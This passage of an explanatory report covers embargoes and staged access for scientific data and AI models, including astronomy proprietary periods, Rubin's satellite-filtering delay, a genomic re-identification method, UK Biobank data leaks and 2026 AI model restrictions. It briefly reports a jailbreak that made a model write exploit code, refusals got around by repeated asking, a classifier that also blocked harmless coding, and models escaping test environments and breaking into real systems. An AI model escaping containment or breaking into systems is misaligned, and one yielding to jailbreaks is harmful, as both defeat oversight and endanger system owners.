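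Planck's delay contributed to the mistake, because the BICEP2 team had no released map and used a slide instead. But the Planck team had a good reason to wait. Even its 2014 dust papers left out 21% of the sky, including the BICEP2 patch, because they covered only regions where instrumental uncertainties were small and dust was the main source of light. The BICEP2 team knew that a better map was coming and could have waited for it, or proposed the joint analysis before its press conference rather than after it. *Cosmic backgrounds of relic gravitons and their absolute normalization* notes that some researchers belonged to both collaborations.

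### Kepler's 400 stars

The dispute over NASA's Kepler telescope concerned data that its team withheld openly and with permission. Kepler, launched in 2009, watched more than 150,000 stars for the slight dimming caused by a planet passing in front. On 15 June 2010, NASA released the first 43 days of data, and the team published a list of 312 candidate planets but withheld data on another 400 stars until February 2011. These were about a quarter of one percent of the stars watched but more than half of those with possible planets. They were also the most interesting, with candidates that might be as small as the Earth, according to Scientific American's *Mass Transits*.

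NASA justified the extra time mainly by the need for accuracy. Natalie Batalha, a member of the team, expected half the candidates to be false alarms. Two stars eclipsing each other behind the target, for example, can look like a planet. JPL's *NASA Releases Kepler Data on Potential Extrasolar Planets* (2010) explains that ruling this out requires ground-based telescopes, which can see Kepler's part of the sky only from spring to early autumn. The team had missed much of one such season because of launch delays. Centauri Dreams' *Kepler* (2010) reported in April that an advisory panel had recommended the extra time. In May, Jon Morse, NASA's head of astrophysics, told astronomers that it was consistent with the spirit of the original agreement on data.

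Some astronomers objected to the Kepler team's decision to withhold data on 400 stars. The need for checks does not fully explain the decision, because the team released 312 other candidates that it had not confirmed either. It could have published all of them with the same warning. Other astronomers could then have used the 2010 season to check the most promising ones, and Batalha said that the team could not follow up every candidate. Withholding the 400 stars also protected the team's chance to get credit for announcing the first Earth-sized planets, which may have been a fair reward for years of work on the telescope but is a separate reason from quality control.

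In July, a team member, Dimitar Sasselov, showed a graph that included candidate planets by size in a TED talk. Some news reports then announced that NASA had found rocky planets with land and water, and some people accused him of leaking the withheld data. Universe Today's *Did Kepler Scientist Leak Data?* disagreed, noting that he had called the planets candidates and revealed little that the team had not said in June. Sasselov later explained that an Earth-sized planet need not be like Earth. NASA had allowed the delay partly to prevent false claims about planets, but the talk still led to some.

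The team's next catalogue, *Characteristics of planetary candidates observed by Kepler, II* (2011), appeared that February and covered the first four months of data. By April 2012, Still's *Kepler* (2012) listed the default proprietary period as "none" and said that the mission would soon produce its planet survey for all astronomers instead of for one team. When Kepler's extended mission began that November, its data became public without any exclusive period. *The Kepler Extended Mission* (2012) welcomed the change on behalf of Planet Hunters, a project whose volunteers search the telescope's data by eye and had already found a planet, PH1. The original team had already had years of early access, so the policy may have changed more because the main mission ended than because of the complaints of 2010.

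### Discoveries and false alarms in open data

PH1 is one of many discoveries that outsiders have made in released data. Some became possible only with better methods. In 2008, astronomers announced they had photographed three planets around the star HR 8799. The next year, David Lafrenière and colleagues reanalyzed Hubble images of the star from 1998, removed its glare with a newer technique and found the outermost planet, HR 8799b. The images had been public for most of that decade, so a shorter proprietary period would not have led to an earlier discovery.

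Outsiders using the Fermi telescope's public data produced a lasting discovery and a false alarm. In 2010, Meng Su, Tracy Slatyer and Douglas Finkbeiner found two huge lobes of gamma rays, now called the Fermi bubbles, which extend about 25,000 light-years above and below the centre of the Milky Way. In 2012, Christoph Weniger reported extra gamma rays at a single energy, which dark matter might have produced. Fermi's own team found a weaker signal after reprocessing the data, and the signal faded as more observations came in.

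Outsiders have also used LIGO's public data to challenge its work and to make discoveries. In 2017, researchers in Copenhagen argued that the noise in LIGO's two detectors was correlated around the time of the first detection, which raised doubts about how well LIGO had separated signal from noise. Others repeated the analysis with the same public data and found no significant correlation. In 2019, a Princeton group reported six more black-hole mergers in data from LIGO's second observing run, three of them with high confidence.

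Particle physics data are harder for outsiders to use, but in 2017 Jesse Thaler's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used them to study how sprays of particles divide after a collision. The data came from CMS, one of the Large Hadron Collider's experiments, which collected them in 2010 and released them in 2014.

JWST's first public images set off something like the rush that Wright warned about. In the summer of 2022, astronomers quickly reported a galaxy whose colours suggested that its light dated from about 250 million years after the Big Bang. Spectra, which measure distance much more reliably, showed in 2023 that the light dated from about a billion years later. A nearer, dusty galaxy can have the same colours as a very distant one, and some astronomers had raised that possibility before the spectra arrived. The same observations confirmed that another galaxy reported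 early on, Maisie's galaxy, was very distant, with light from roughly 390 million years after the Big Bang. The mistaken claim about the first galaxy still helped to show which galaxies were worth observing again.

### How much harm, and how often

The damage in these cases was mostly to credit and accuracy. Other scientists corrected most of the errors, sometimes within months. Credit was harder to repair, and the space for Haumea's discoverer remains blank. The false alarms have faded, but outsiders also found the Fermi bubbles, several black-hole mergers and a planet in a ten-year-old image, all of which remain useful.

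These cases can't be used to estimate how often either outcome occurs. People remember Haumea because two teams fought over it in public, and BICEP2 because its claim was so important. A team that quietly abandons a project after a rival publishes leaves no dispute to report, and most archival papers don't attract attention. Generalizing from the scandals and from successes like the Fermi bubbles would therefore overstate both the danger of early access and the benefit of open archives.

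In all three early exposures, others used information that the data holders had already shown or posted, and nobody broke into a computer. A longer proprietary period would not have prevented these exposures, because they happened during the period, through conference talks and an unprotected website. Password protection would have kept outsiders away from Brown's telescope records, but not from the conference summary that prompted the search.

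Partly released data carry a particular risk of error, because a slide shows the result without the calibration notes that would accompany a proper release. PAMELA's points turned out to be right and Planck's map was misleading, but the audience would have had trouble telling this from the slides. When the BICEP2 claim was doubted, outsiders could show that dust might explain it, but settling the question required Planck's unreleased data. The LIGO noise claim was easier to test because the critics and the people answering them had the same files.

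These corrections worked because the harm was to scientific knowledge and reputations. They would do little for a patient whose medical records had leaked.

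## Data held back for security or privacy

Releasing some research data could harm people other than the scientists who collected it. An image of the night sky can show where a spy satellite is, and a medical record can reveal a volunteer's illnesses. Organisations that hold such data can delay its release until the information is out of date, make users promise to follow rules, or keep the data on computers they control. The last two methods have both failed at UK Biobank, a British collection of health data.

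### Spy satellites in the Rubin Observatory's images

The Rubin Observatory detects secret satellites, so its funders, the US National Science Foundation and Department of Energy, require it to hold back its full images for at least 80 hours (O’Mullane, Allbery and colleagues, *Rubin Observatory Data Security Standards Implementation*, 2023). The agencies can ask for a longer delay in particular cases. The observatory's *Early Science Program*, updated in July 2026, a month after the ten-year survey began, still lists the delay as 80 hours. It applies even to scientists whose data rights exempt them from the usual two-year wait.

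*When a Telescope Is a National-Security Risk* (Andersen, 2024) describes how the two sides arrived at that figure. In early 2023 the observatory's director, Željko Ivezić, negotiated through intermediaries with an agency whose name he never learned. He asked to release the images after 10 hours, and the agency wanted a delay closer to seven days. Ivezić mainly feared a repeat of what had happened to Pan-STARRS, a survey in Hawaii. He said the Air Force had routed its images through a military facility and returned them with the satellites blacked out, which did a lot of damage to the science. Rubin releases its images unaltered after the delay.

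Each image goes through several steps:

1. The observatory encrypts the image in Chile and sends it to SLAC, a national laboratory in California.
2. Software compares it with earlier images of the same patch of sky and cuts out a small picture around anything new.
3. The software drops any object that matches a restricted catalogue of satellites, that moves faster than 10 degrees a day against the stars, or whose speed it cannot determine.
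4. About a minute after the exposure, the remaining small pictures and their positions go out as public alerts.
5. After 80 hours, the full image moves from an encrypted store to the ordinary archive.

The speed limit removes nearly everything in orbit around the Earth. Even a geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the ground, moves past the stars at about 360 degrees a day. An asteroid about to hit the Earth might also move fast enough to be removed, so SLAC can send details of possible impactors to the Minor Planet Center during the 80 hours.

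The catalogue of satellites is secret. Rubin Observatory's *Rules of Engagement for Accessing Data During the Embargo Period* restricts it to people on an approved list and allows it to be held only in a computer's working memory, never on a disk. The rules for the images are looser. Staff who need the images for their jobs can see them immediately and keep temporary copies on their laptops, provided they delete them after use. The funding agencies did not ask for background checks on these staff.

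O'Mullane and colleagues put the cost of the security measures at $4.35 million to set up and $12.1 million over ten years of operation. Together that is less than 2% of the telescope's cost of about $1 billion. In 2021, Rubin Observatory engineers wrote that the vast majority of the images were probably not sensitive, and asked whether they would still need to encrypt everything if a delay made the images safe. The final rules require both encryption and delay.

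After consulting astronomers, the observatory concluded that waiting 80 hours would not significantly affect most research. Supernovae are an exception, because some of the best evidence about why a star exploded lasts only hours or days. The public alerts help, since each includes a small picture and a year of brightness measurements at that position. But Sand, Subrayan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nearby Supernova Science in the Era of High Cadence, Deep Time Domain* that astronomers also need to look for light too faint to trigger an alert. If another telescope finds a supernova on Tuesday in a place that Rubin photographed on Monday night, Rubin's image might show the first faint glow of the explosion, or that it had not yet begun, but nobody outside the observatory can check until Friday.

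Sand and colleagues ask the agencies to waive the delay around galaxies within roughly 330 to 650 million light-years. The request seems reasonable if the observatory releases only a small area around each galaxy, since satellites would be crossing few of those areas at any given moment. Releasing the whole image would defeat the purpose of the rule.

The delay protects a satellite only if its recorded position is out of date by the time the data is released. Andersen writes that spy satellites change course often enough that a three-day-old streak of light would not reveal where they are now. A satellite in a steady orbit is harder to protect, because sightings on several nights might be enough to predict its path, as they were for Haumea. Foreign governments can also look for satellites with their own telescopes. In Aspen Public Radio's interview *This powerful space telescope could be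 a national secure risk* (2024), Andersen accepted that point but said that an intelligence agency having such images was different from every astronomer having them.

### Genetic summaries that reveal who took part

A delay of days or years wouldn't make a person's genome safe to publish, because it stays the same for life and relatives share much of it. Geneticists once thought they could avoid this problem by publishing only averages. To find genes linked to a disease, they compare people with and without it at hundreds of thousands of sites where human DNA commonly varies. They would then publish how common each variant was in each group.

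Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that such averages can reveal whether a particular person was in the group. Their method gives the person a score at each site:

*D* = |*Y* − *P*| − |*Y* − *M*|.

Here *Y* is the share of the person's two copies that are a given variant (0, 0.5 or 1), *P* is the variant's frequency in the general population, and *M* is its frequency in the study group. The score is positive when the person resembles the study group more than the general population.

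In an invented study of 100 people, one participant, Anna, has two copies of a variant with a population frequency of 0.3, so her *Y* is 1. If the other 99 people match the population exactly, Anna's presence raises the study's frequency from 0.3 to 0.307, and her score is 0.7 − 0.693 = 0.007. At sites where she has one copy or none, her score is a little lower, and her average over many such sites is about 0.003.

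In practice, the other 99 people will not match the population exactly. By chance, the study's frequency at each site will typically differ from the population's by about 0.03, ten times Anna's average score. But these differences are positive at some sites and negative at others, so averaging the scores shrinks their effect, while Anna's own effect remains.

| Independent sites | Anna's average score | Typical chance variation in the average | Score divided by chance variation |
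|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.0003 | 9 |

Someone who did not take part would have an average score close to zero. With 10,000 sites, the two cases are easy to tell apart. The example assumes that the population frequencies are known exactly and that the participants come from that population. If the participants' ancestry differs from that of the comparison population, outsiders with ancestry similar to theirs could look like participants.

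To use the method, someone would already need Anna's genetic data, perhaps from a DNA sample or a testing company. They would learn only whether she took part, but in a study of a disease, being in the patient group means having the disease. Homer and colleagues tested the method on real DNA mixtures and could detect people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the total.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) responded in 2008 by removing these summaries from public view and giving them only to approved researchers. In 2018, it made the summaries from most studies public again, but kept the restriction where the submitting institution considered the data sensitive, for example because the participants came from a small, isolated population or had a stigmatised condition. The method still worked, but NIH now judged that for most studies the benefits of open summaries outweighed a small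 privacy risk.

NIH has always required researchers to get approval before using genetic data on individuals. A senior researcher describes the planned work, and an official of the researcher's institution signs the application. A committee of NIH staff then checks that the work fits what participants agreed to, since some consented only to research on a particular disease. Users must promise to store the data securely, not to pass them on and not to try to identify anyone. They must also report any breach and renew their approval each year.

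NIH's early rules also protected the scientists who had supplied the data. For up to a year, other approved users could analyse the data but not publish. In 2009, a group at Yale University published a study of the genetics of addiction in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* a few weeks before such an embargo ended, and had to retract it. The breach harmed no participant's privacy, and it was easy to detect because journal articles are public. A user who secretly tries to identify a participant leaves much less evidence. NIH dropped the embargo on publication in its 2014 policy.

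In 2025, NIH told approved users not to share generative AI models trained on controlled data with people who lacked approval. Such models can memorise and reproduce parts of their training data, so sharing a model could also disclose the data.

### UK Biobank

UK Biobank is a charity that holds health and genetic data from 500,000 volunteers. More than 20,000 scientists around the world have had approval to use the data. An ethics committee approves UK Biobank as a whole, and UK Biobank then vets the researchers itself, according to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data*. Researchers receive de-identified data, from which UK Biobank has removed names, addresses, exact dates of birth and health service numbers.

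When access began in 2012, UK Biobank sent copies of its data to researchers, who signed a contract not to share the copies and to delete them when the project ended. Around 2020, it introduced an online platform where researchers could analyse genome data too large to send out easily. In mid-2024, it made the platform compulsory for nearly all researchers and nearly all its data.

By then, some of the copies had reached the public internet. Journals often ask scientists to publish the code behind a paper, and a few scientists had posted participants' data along with their code. UK Biobank first found a case in 2022. It later introduced compulsory training, a tool that checks code before publication and a daily automated search for exposed data. In March 2026, The Guardian reported on the exposures and showed that it could find one volunteer's record using health details she had supplied.

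Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, told participants that this was not a failure of confidentiality, because the volunteer had given the newspaper the details herself. He said there was no evidence that anyone had been identified against their will. But a relative or an employer might already know similar details about someone, and UK Biobank would have no obvious way of finding out if they had used those details to search leaked data.

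About five weeks later, an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank found two more listings. Murray (2026) said in *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* that at least one of the three appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers, though without names or contact details. Alibaba removed the listings.

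UK Biobank (2026) published its oversight committee's account in June. The committee traced one listing to Second Xiangya Hospital, where a postgraduate outside the approved project had used a colleague's login, and another to Tongji Hospital, where a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account. The third involved a project at two other Chinese hospitals. The platform restricted downloads of participants' records but let researchers download their results, and nobody checked whether a results file contained records. The committee believed that in all three cases people had altered the data and then taken them off the platform.

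Neither the committee nor Alibaba believed anyone had bought the data, but the committee acknowledged that it had little opportunity to verify the facts independently. Removing a listing also does not delete the seller's copy.

UK Biobank banned the researchers and institutions involved, closed the platform to everyone and wrote to all its participants. The committee apologised because UK Biobank had been too slow to police how researchers used the data. Its nine recommendations included an outside security review, a dedicated security team, audits to confirm that researchers had deleted old downloads, and research into how easily someone could identify participants. It also said the platform should stay closed until UK Biobank could check everything that researchers take out. UK Biobank had been buying an automated system for this before the breach, but did not expect it to be running until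 early 2027, so people would have to check by hand at first.

medConfidential's *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again*, from a group that campaigns for medical privacy, criticises the review for leaving out more than 500 earlier occasions when participants' data had appeared online. It says much of that data is still uncontrolled. The committee did recommend better searches for exposed data, but a fuller account of the earlier cases would have helped show how often researchers broke their promises. Most of the committee's members also already sat on UK Biobank's own committees, though an independent risk expert advised them.

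UK Biobank planned to reopen the platform in phases from September 2026, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026). In mid-September, researchers commenting on UK Biobank's notice about the plan, *UKB-RAP* (2026), were still waiting. In October, Collins said an independent security firm had found that the platform met its requirements. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported on 13 November that UK Biobank was awaiting approval from the government and health data authorities. By then, the breach had kept thousands of researchers who had done nothing wrong from using the data for more than six months.

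### What each safeguard assumes

By the time Rubin's delay ends, an image should no longer be sensitive, so security does not depend on how astronomers handle it. The delay also has a fixed end, which lets astronomers plan around it. But a delay like this works only for secrets that go out of date quickly, so it would not suit health data.

Rules for approved users depend on people keeping their promises. At UK Biobank, scientists who had agreed to the rules still posted data by accident, and at least two of the people behind the sale listings were not registered on the projects. Vetting checks the applicant, but someone else may later log in. Penalties also have little effect on someone who expects never to be caught, and UK Biobank learned of the sale only because another researcher reported it. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues from this case that oversight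 must continue after approval, with records of what users do and institutions accountable for it.

A secure research environment, where users work on data that stay on the holder's computers, relies less on promises, but it depends on the holder controlling what leaves. UK Biobank's platform lacked that control, because researchers could take out files that nobody had inspected. The US Census Bureau inspects every result, but UK Biobank has far more users and expects manual checks to take a great deal of staff time.

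The committee said that checking outputs should make a repeat of the April breach impossible. That is plausible for a file with hundreds of thousands of records, but someone with a borrowed login could still photograph a few records on a screen, much as physicists photographed the PAMELA slide. Checkers must also let summaries through, since these are the results researchers want. Homer and colleagues showed that a table of averages can reveal who took part even though it contains no individual's record. A checker therefore has to consider how many people and genetic sites a summary covers, as well as whether it includes anyone's personal data.

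The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (July 2026) sets out what the UK government expects of organisations that share genetic data. It uses the Five Safes, a framework for checking whether the users, their projects, the computing environment, the data and the outputs are each safe enough. A weakness in one safeguard need not expose the data if the others work. At UK Biobank, people got into the platform with a borrowed login and took data out because the output check was missing. Working controls on either logins or outputs would probably have stopped them.

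None of these measures can recall the copies that researchers downloaded under the old system. UK Biobank requires researchers to delete those copies when their current projects end, and the last of these projects ends in early 2027. It can audit whether they have done so, but it cannot delete the files itself.

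## Staged releases of AI models and how long they held

AI developers, like UK Biobank, cannot recall files that others have downloaded, so several have widened access to their models in steps. Since 2019, the restricted stages have lasted from about a week to nearly nine months.

### GPT-2 and LLaMA

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several convincing paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. It released the 355-million-weight version in May, the 774-million version on 20 August and the 1.5-billion version on 5 November.

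By then, a replica had been public for 75 days. On 22 August, two students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had released their own model of the same size as the largest GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that others could easily do the same, and that researchers needed a large model to learn how to detect machine-written text. OpenAI's exclusive hold on a model of that size had lasted just over six months.

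In the months between releases, OpenAI studied the model with outside researchers. In one survey, readers rated the credibility of text from the three larger versions at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. By that measure, most of the increase came with the August release, and withholding the last version achieved little. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That does not show that the delay prevented harm, since people may have had little use for such a model in 2019.

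OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by size, and anyone could download each version as it came out. Meta restricted access to its LLaMA model by user. On 24 February 2023, it offered the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. On 3 March, someone posted a link to a copy on the web forum 4chan. Meta asked some websites to take copies down, but it could not recall them. As at UK Biobank, approving applicants did not control what happened to the files afterwards. Meta let anyone download the next version, Llama 2, in July 2023, according to the timeline in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026).

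### Restricted releases in 2026

In 2026, the leading American developers kept the weights of their strongest models private and restricted who could use the models. The first prominent case was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, and had written working exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in) without human guidance.

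Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to a small group of trusted organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The aim was to let them prepare defences before the public had such a model, according to *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, an essay by Thinking Machines, which develops open-weight models. Bloomberg reported that month that a few unauthorised people had accessed the model through an outside contractor's systems, and Anthropic said it was investigating.

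On 2 June, President Trump signed an order on AI and security, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). It gave officials until 1 August to design a voluntary scheme for reviewing the most capable models. The National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to "other trusted partners". Another law firm's summary, Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, says that officials would help choose those partners, but that the order did not authorise compulsory licensing.

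The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Sean Cooksey called the cut a minor win for the technology industry in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, but added that companies still feared a voluntary system would become mandatory.

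#### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released its next model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was limited to a small number of Glasswing partners, who could use it only for defensive work. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from all customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the order gave no specific details of the security concern.

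Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had tried the same tasks on weaker models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same flaws, and every model tested could produce the exploit code. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding work more often.

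Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first, when the government restored access for some American organisations on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after the withdrawal, as Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Customers could use Fable 5 again the next day.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the jailbreak, but some outsiders agreed with it. O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those that other public models pose. If he is right, attackers could get most of what the withdrawal kept from them elsewhere. But the withdrawal did show that a developer with control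 of the weights can take a model away from hundreds of millions of people and return it with a fix.

#### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI restricted its next flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from the start. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a launch in advance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer. OpenAI released the model to about 20 unnamed customers on 26 June.

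OpenAI complied but objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not "become the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those defending computer systems. It still used the preview to find out whether its safeguards let legitimate users do normal work. A small group of trusted customers can report false alarms but is unlikely to include anyone who wants to cause harm. To test the safeguards against attack, OpenAI relied on hired testers and an automated search for jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 hours of processor time.

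The restricted stage lasted 13 days. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July with the government's approval. Quartz (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the model and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Altman said officials had raised concerns for the company to resolve.

Later that month, the government was also reported to be choosing who could join Project Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme called Daybreak. The White House called participation voluntary, but people who spoke to the broadcaster CNBC disagreed (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*).

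#### Two releases at the end of the year

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. During those 12 days, the company could have changed or withdrawn the model for everyone.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its newest model by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that without better safeguards the model was more likely to be misused or to take unauthorised actions such as hacking. During the summer, models from several companies had escaped their test environments, and some had broken into real systems. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

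Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of the model, whereas a proprietary period does not limit how a team uses its own data. An observing team can do little damage with its spectra, but a developer's staff may let a model act on real computer systems long before any customer has it.

| Model | Who had access | How long | What ended the restriction | What was learned meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
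| GPT-2, largest version | OpenAI and research partners | About six months | Students released a replica | Its text was only slightly more credible than the next size down |
| LLaMA | Approved researchers | About a week | Someone leaked the weights | Vetting applicants did not prevent copying |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Glasswing partners | About two months | Anthropic released Fable 5, a similar model with strong safeguards | The model could find serious flaws in widely used software |
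| Claude Fable 5 | No customers, after three days of public access | 19 days | The government lifted its controls | Weaker models could find the same flaws |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners, then no customers for two weeks, then some US organisations | Still restricted on 9 July | Only partly lifted by then | As for Fable 5, which is the same underlying model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 approved customers | 13 days | The government approved a general release | Officials found concerns for OpenAI to resolve |
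| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Users of Moonshot's own service | 12 days | Moonshot published the weights | No findings tied to the interval |
| Anthropic's newest model | Anthropic staff, with limits | Six weeks planned, from 30 November | Not yet ended | Safeguards still in development |

### Replication lag

Withholding a model keeps its abilities scarce only until others build one that matches it, a delay called the replication lag. If the lag is four months, a 30-day review would end well before others catch up. But if the developer kept the model to itself for twelve months, as a team using JWST can with its data, people could get the same abilities elsewhere for the last eight. OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 for nearly nine months, but the students had built a model of the same size after six.

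Most estimates of the lag compare open-weight models with the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days between the public release of a model's weights and the first day that a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score on an index of many tests. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, and Amazon's Ergo, whose weights were released on 1 December, was 175 days behind Fable 5.

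Kimi matched a particular closed model after a lag of 64 days. The lag then grows by a day for each day without a better open-weight model, so by 3 December the best downloadable abilities were 93 days old.

Raschka's scores also set an upper bound on how long open models lacked Fable 5's overall ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo, and no closed model had reached Kimi's score before Fable 5.1, so Kimi must have outscored the original Fable 5. By 4 November, 148 days after Fable 5's launch, anyone with enough hardware could download a model that was better overall, though not necessarily better at hacking.

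How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends heavily on the test. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about 3.4 months behind on a general index, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?*. In hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it matched models four months older on 70 short tasks. On a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly worse than the strongest closed American models.

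*How far behind are open models?* combined results from 17 sets of tests and found a wider gap between open and closed models on private tests than on public ones. Models may have been trained on the public test questions, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the leading models by an average of four months since January. It later estimated a longer lag for hacking in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured the lag by the length of the tasks that models can complete and got a figure close to Epoch AI's four-month average.

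| Estimate | What it measures | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
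| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo, at release |

It is unclear whether the gap is narrowing or widening. AISI found that the gap in hacking was between six and ten months in 2025 and had since narrowed, but Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap was higher in 2026 than its earlier figure of three months. It would be unwise to set a delay on the assumption that the gap will stay the same.

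These figures probably understate how long a capability can stay restricted, because they count from the closed model's public release. Developers have usually had the model for some time by then, and their partners may have too. A developer may also slow its rivals by sharing less, since they can learn from its papers and train their own models on its model's answers. However, another closed-model developer may match a restricted model before any open-weight developer does. The restriction would then no longer keep the capability from ordinary customers, although the rival could still control how people used its model.

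The restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were both shorter than the estimated lag, as is Anthropic's planned six-week delay. Both restrictions could therefore have done some good, depending on what the developers and their partners achieved in those weeks.

### Widening access as the evidence allows

A developer that hosts its model can correct a mistake, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's classifier. Once people have copies of the weights, the developer cannot make them install a fix, and they can often remove the safeguards trained into the model. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI got around this by asking a few more times, without having to remove the safeguards.

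Thinking Machines therefore proposes that developers widen access only when the evidence supports it. At each step, a developer would choose the most open option that its evidence can justify:

1. Defenders get early use of the model through an interface, to find and repair weaknesses.
2. Vetted defenders can also fine-tune it, for example to build better tools for detecting attacks.
3. Vetted safety researchers get access to its internals.
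4. The public gets monitored access, which reveals patterns of misuse.
5. The developer publishes the weights, if it is satisfied that both the model and the defences around it are ready.

These steps can overlap, and Thinking Machines stresses that they need not end in open weights. A model that is too risky today may become less risky as defences improve. The second step has some precedent in a US government competition for automated cyber defence, where the winning team had fine-tuned a model to find and repair flaws.

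Before publishing the weights of its Inkling models, Thinking Machines tested them itself and gave four outside organisations early access. It also trained versions to comply with harmful requests, since users could do the same. These versions performed about as well as existing open-weight models on tests of hacking and of chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge. The company concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk.

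Testing a model with its refusals removed is the right approach, because weights cannot be recalled once they are released. Comparing the model with existing open-weight models is less reassuring. If every developer does this, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest, and small increases in risk could add up to a large one. Thinking Machines agrees that matching existing models is not sufficient and says it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use. But it has not yet defined what evidence would justify each step of a staged release or what would stop the process. It also sells a fine-tuning service of the kind it recommends as an intermediate stage.

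#### Who gets early access

Staged access gives an advantage to whoever is admitted first. Glasswing's known partners include some of the largest technology companies, and the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were all American. Large firms run much of the software that others depend on, so helping them first can protect many people. But these firms also compete with firms that have to wait, and a hospital, or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program, may need help more.

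Shevlane suggested that governments could take over decisions about access, and in June 2026 the US government did so for GPT-5.6 Sol. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were choosing company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight." The change gave the public little more say, because the scheme Trump had ordered three weeks earlier was unfinished. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

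The White House's voluntary scheme did not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A closed American model could therefore face a review while a developer elsewhere published the weights of a similarly capable model. Officials have some time before that happens because open models lag behind closed ones, but reviewing only closed models does not lengthen the lag.

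#### Whether defenders use the time

A head start is useful only if it leads to repairs that people install. Suppose partners take one month to find the flaws in a program and another to repair them, and most users take three months to install the update. The whole process takes five months, so if the replication lag is four months, attackers could get an equally capable model while many computers are still exposed.

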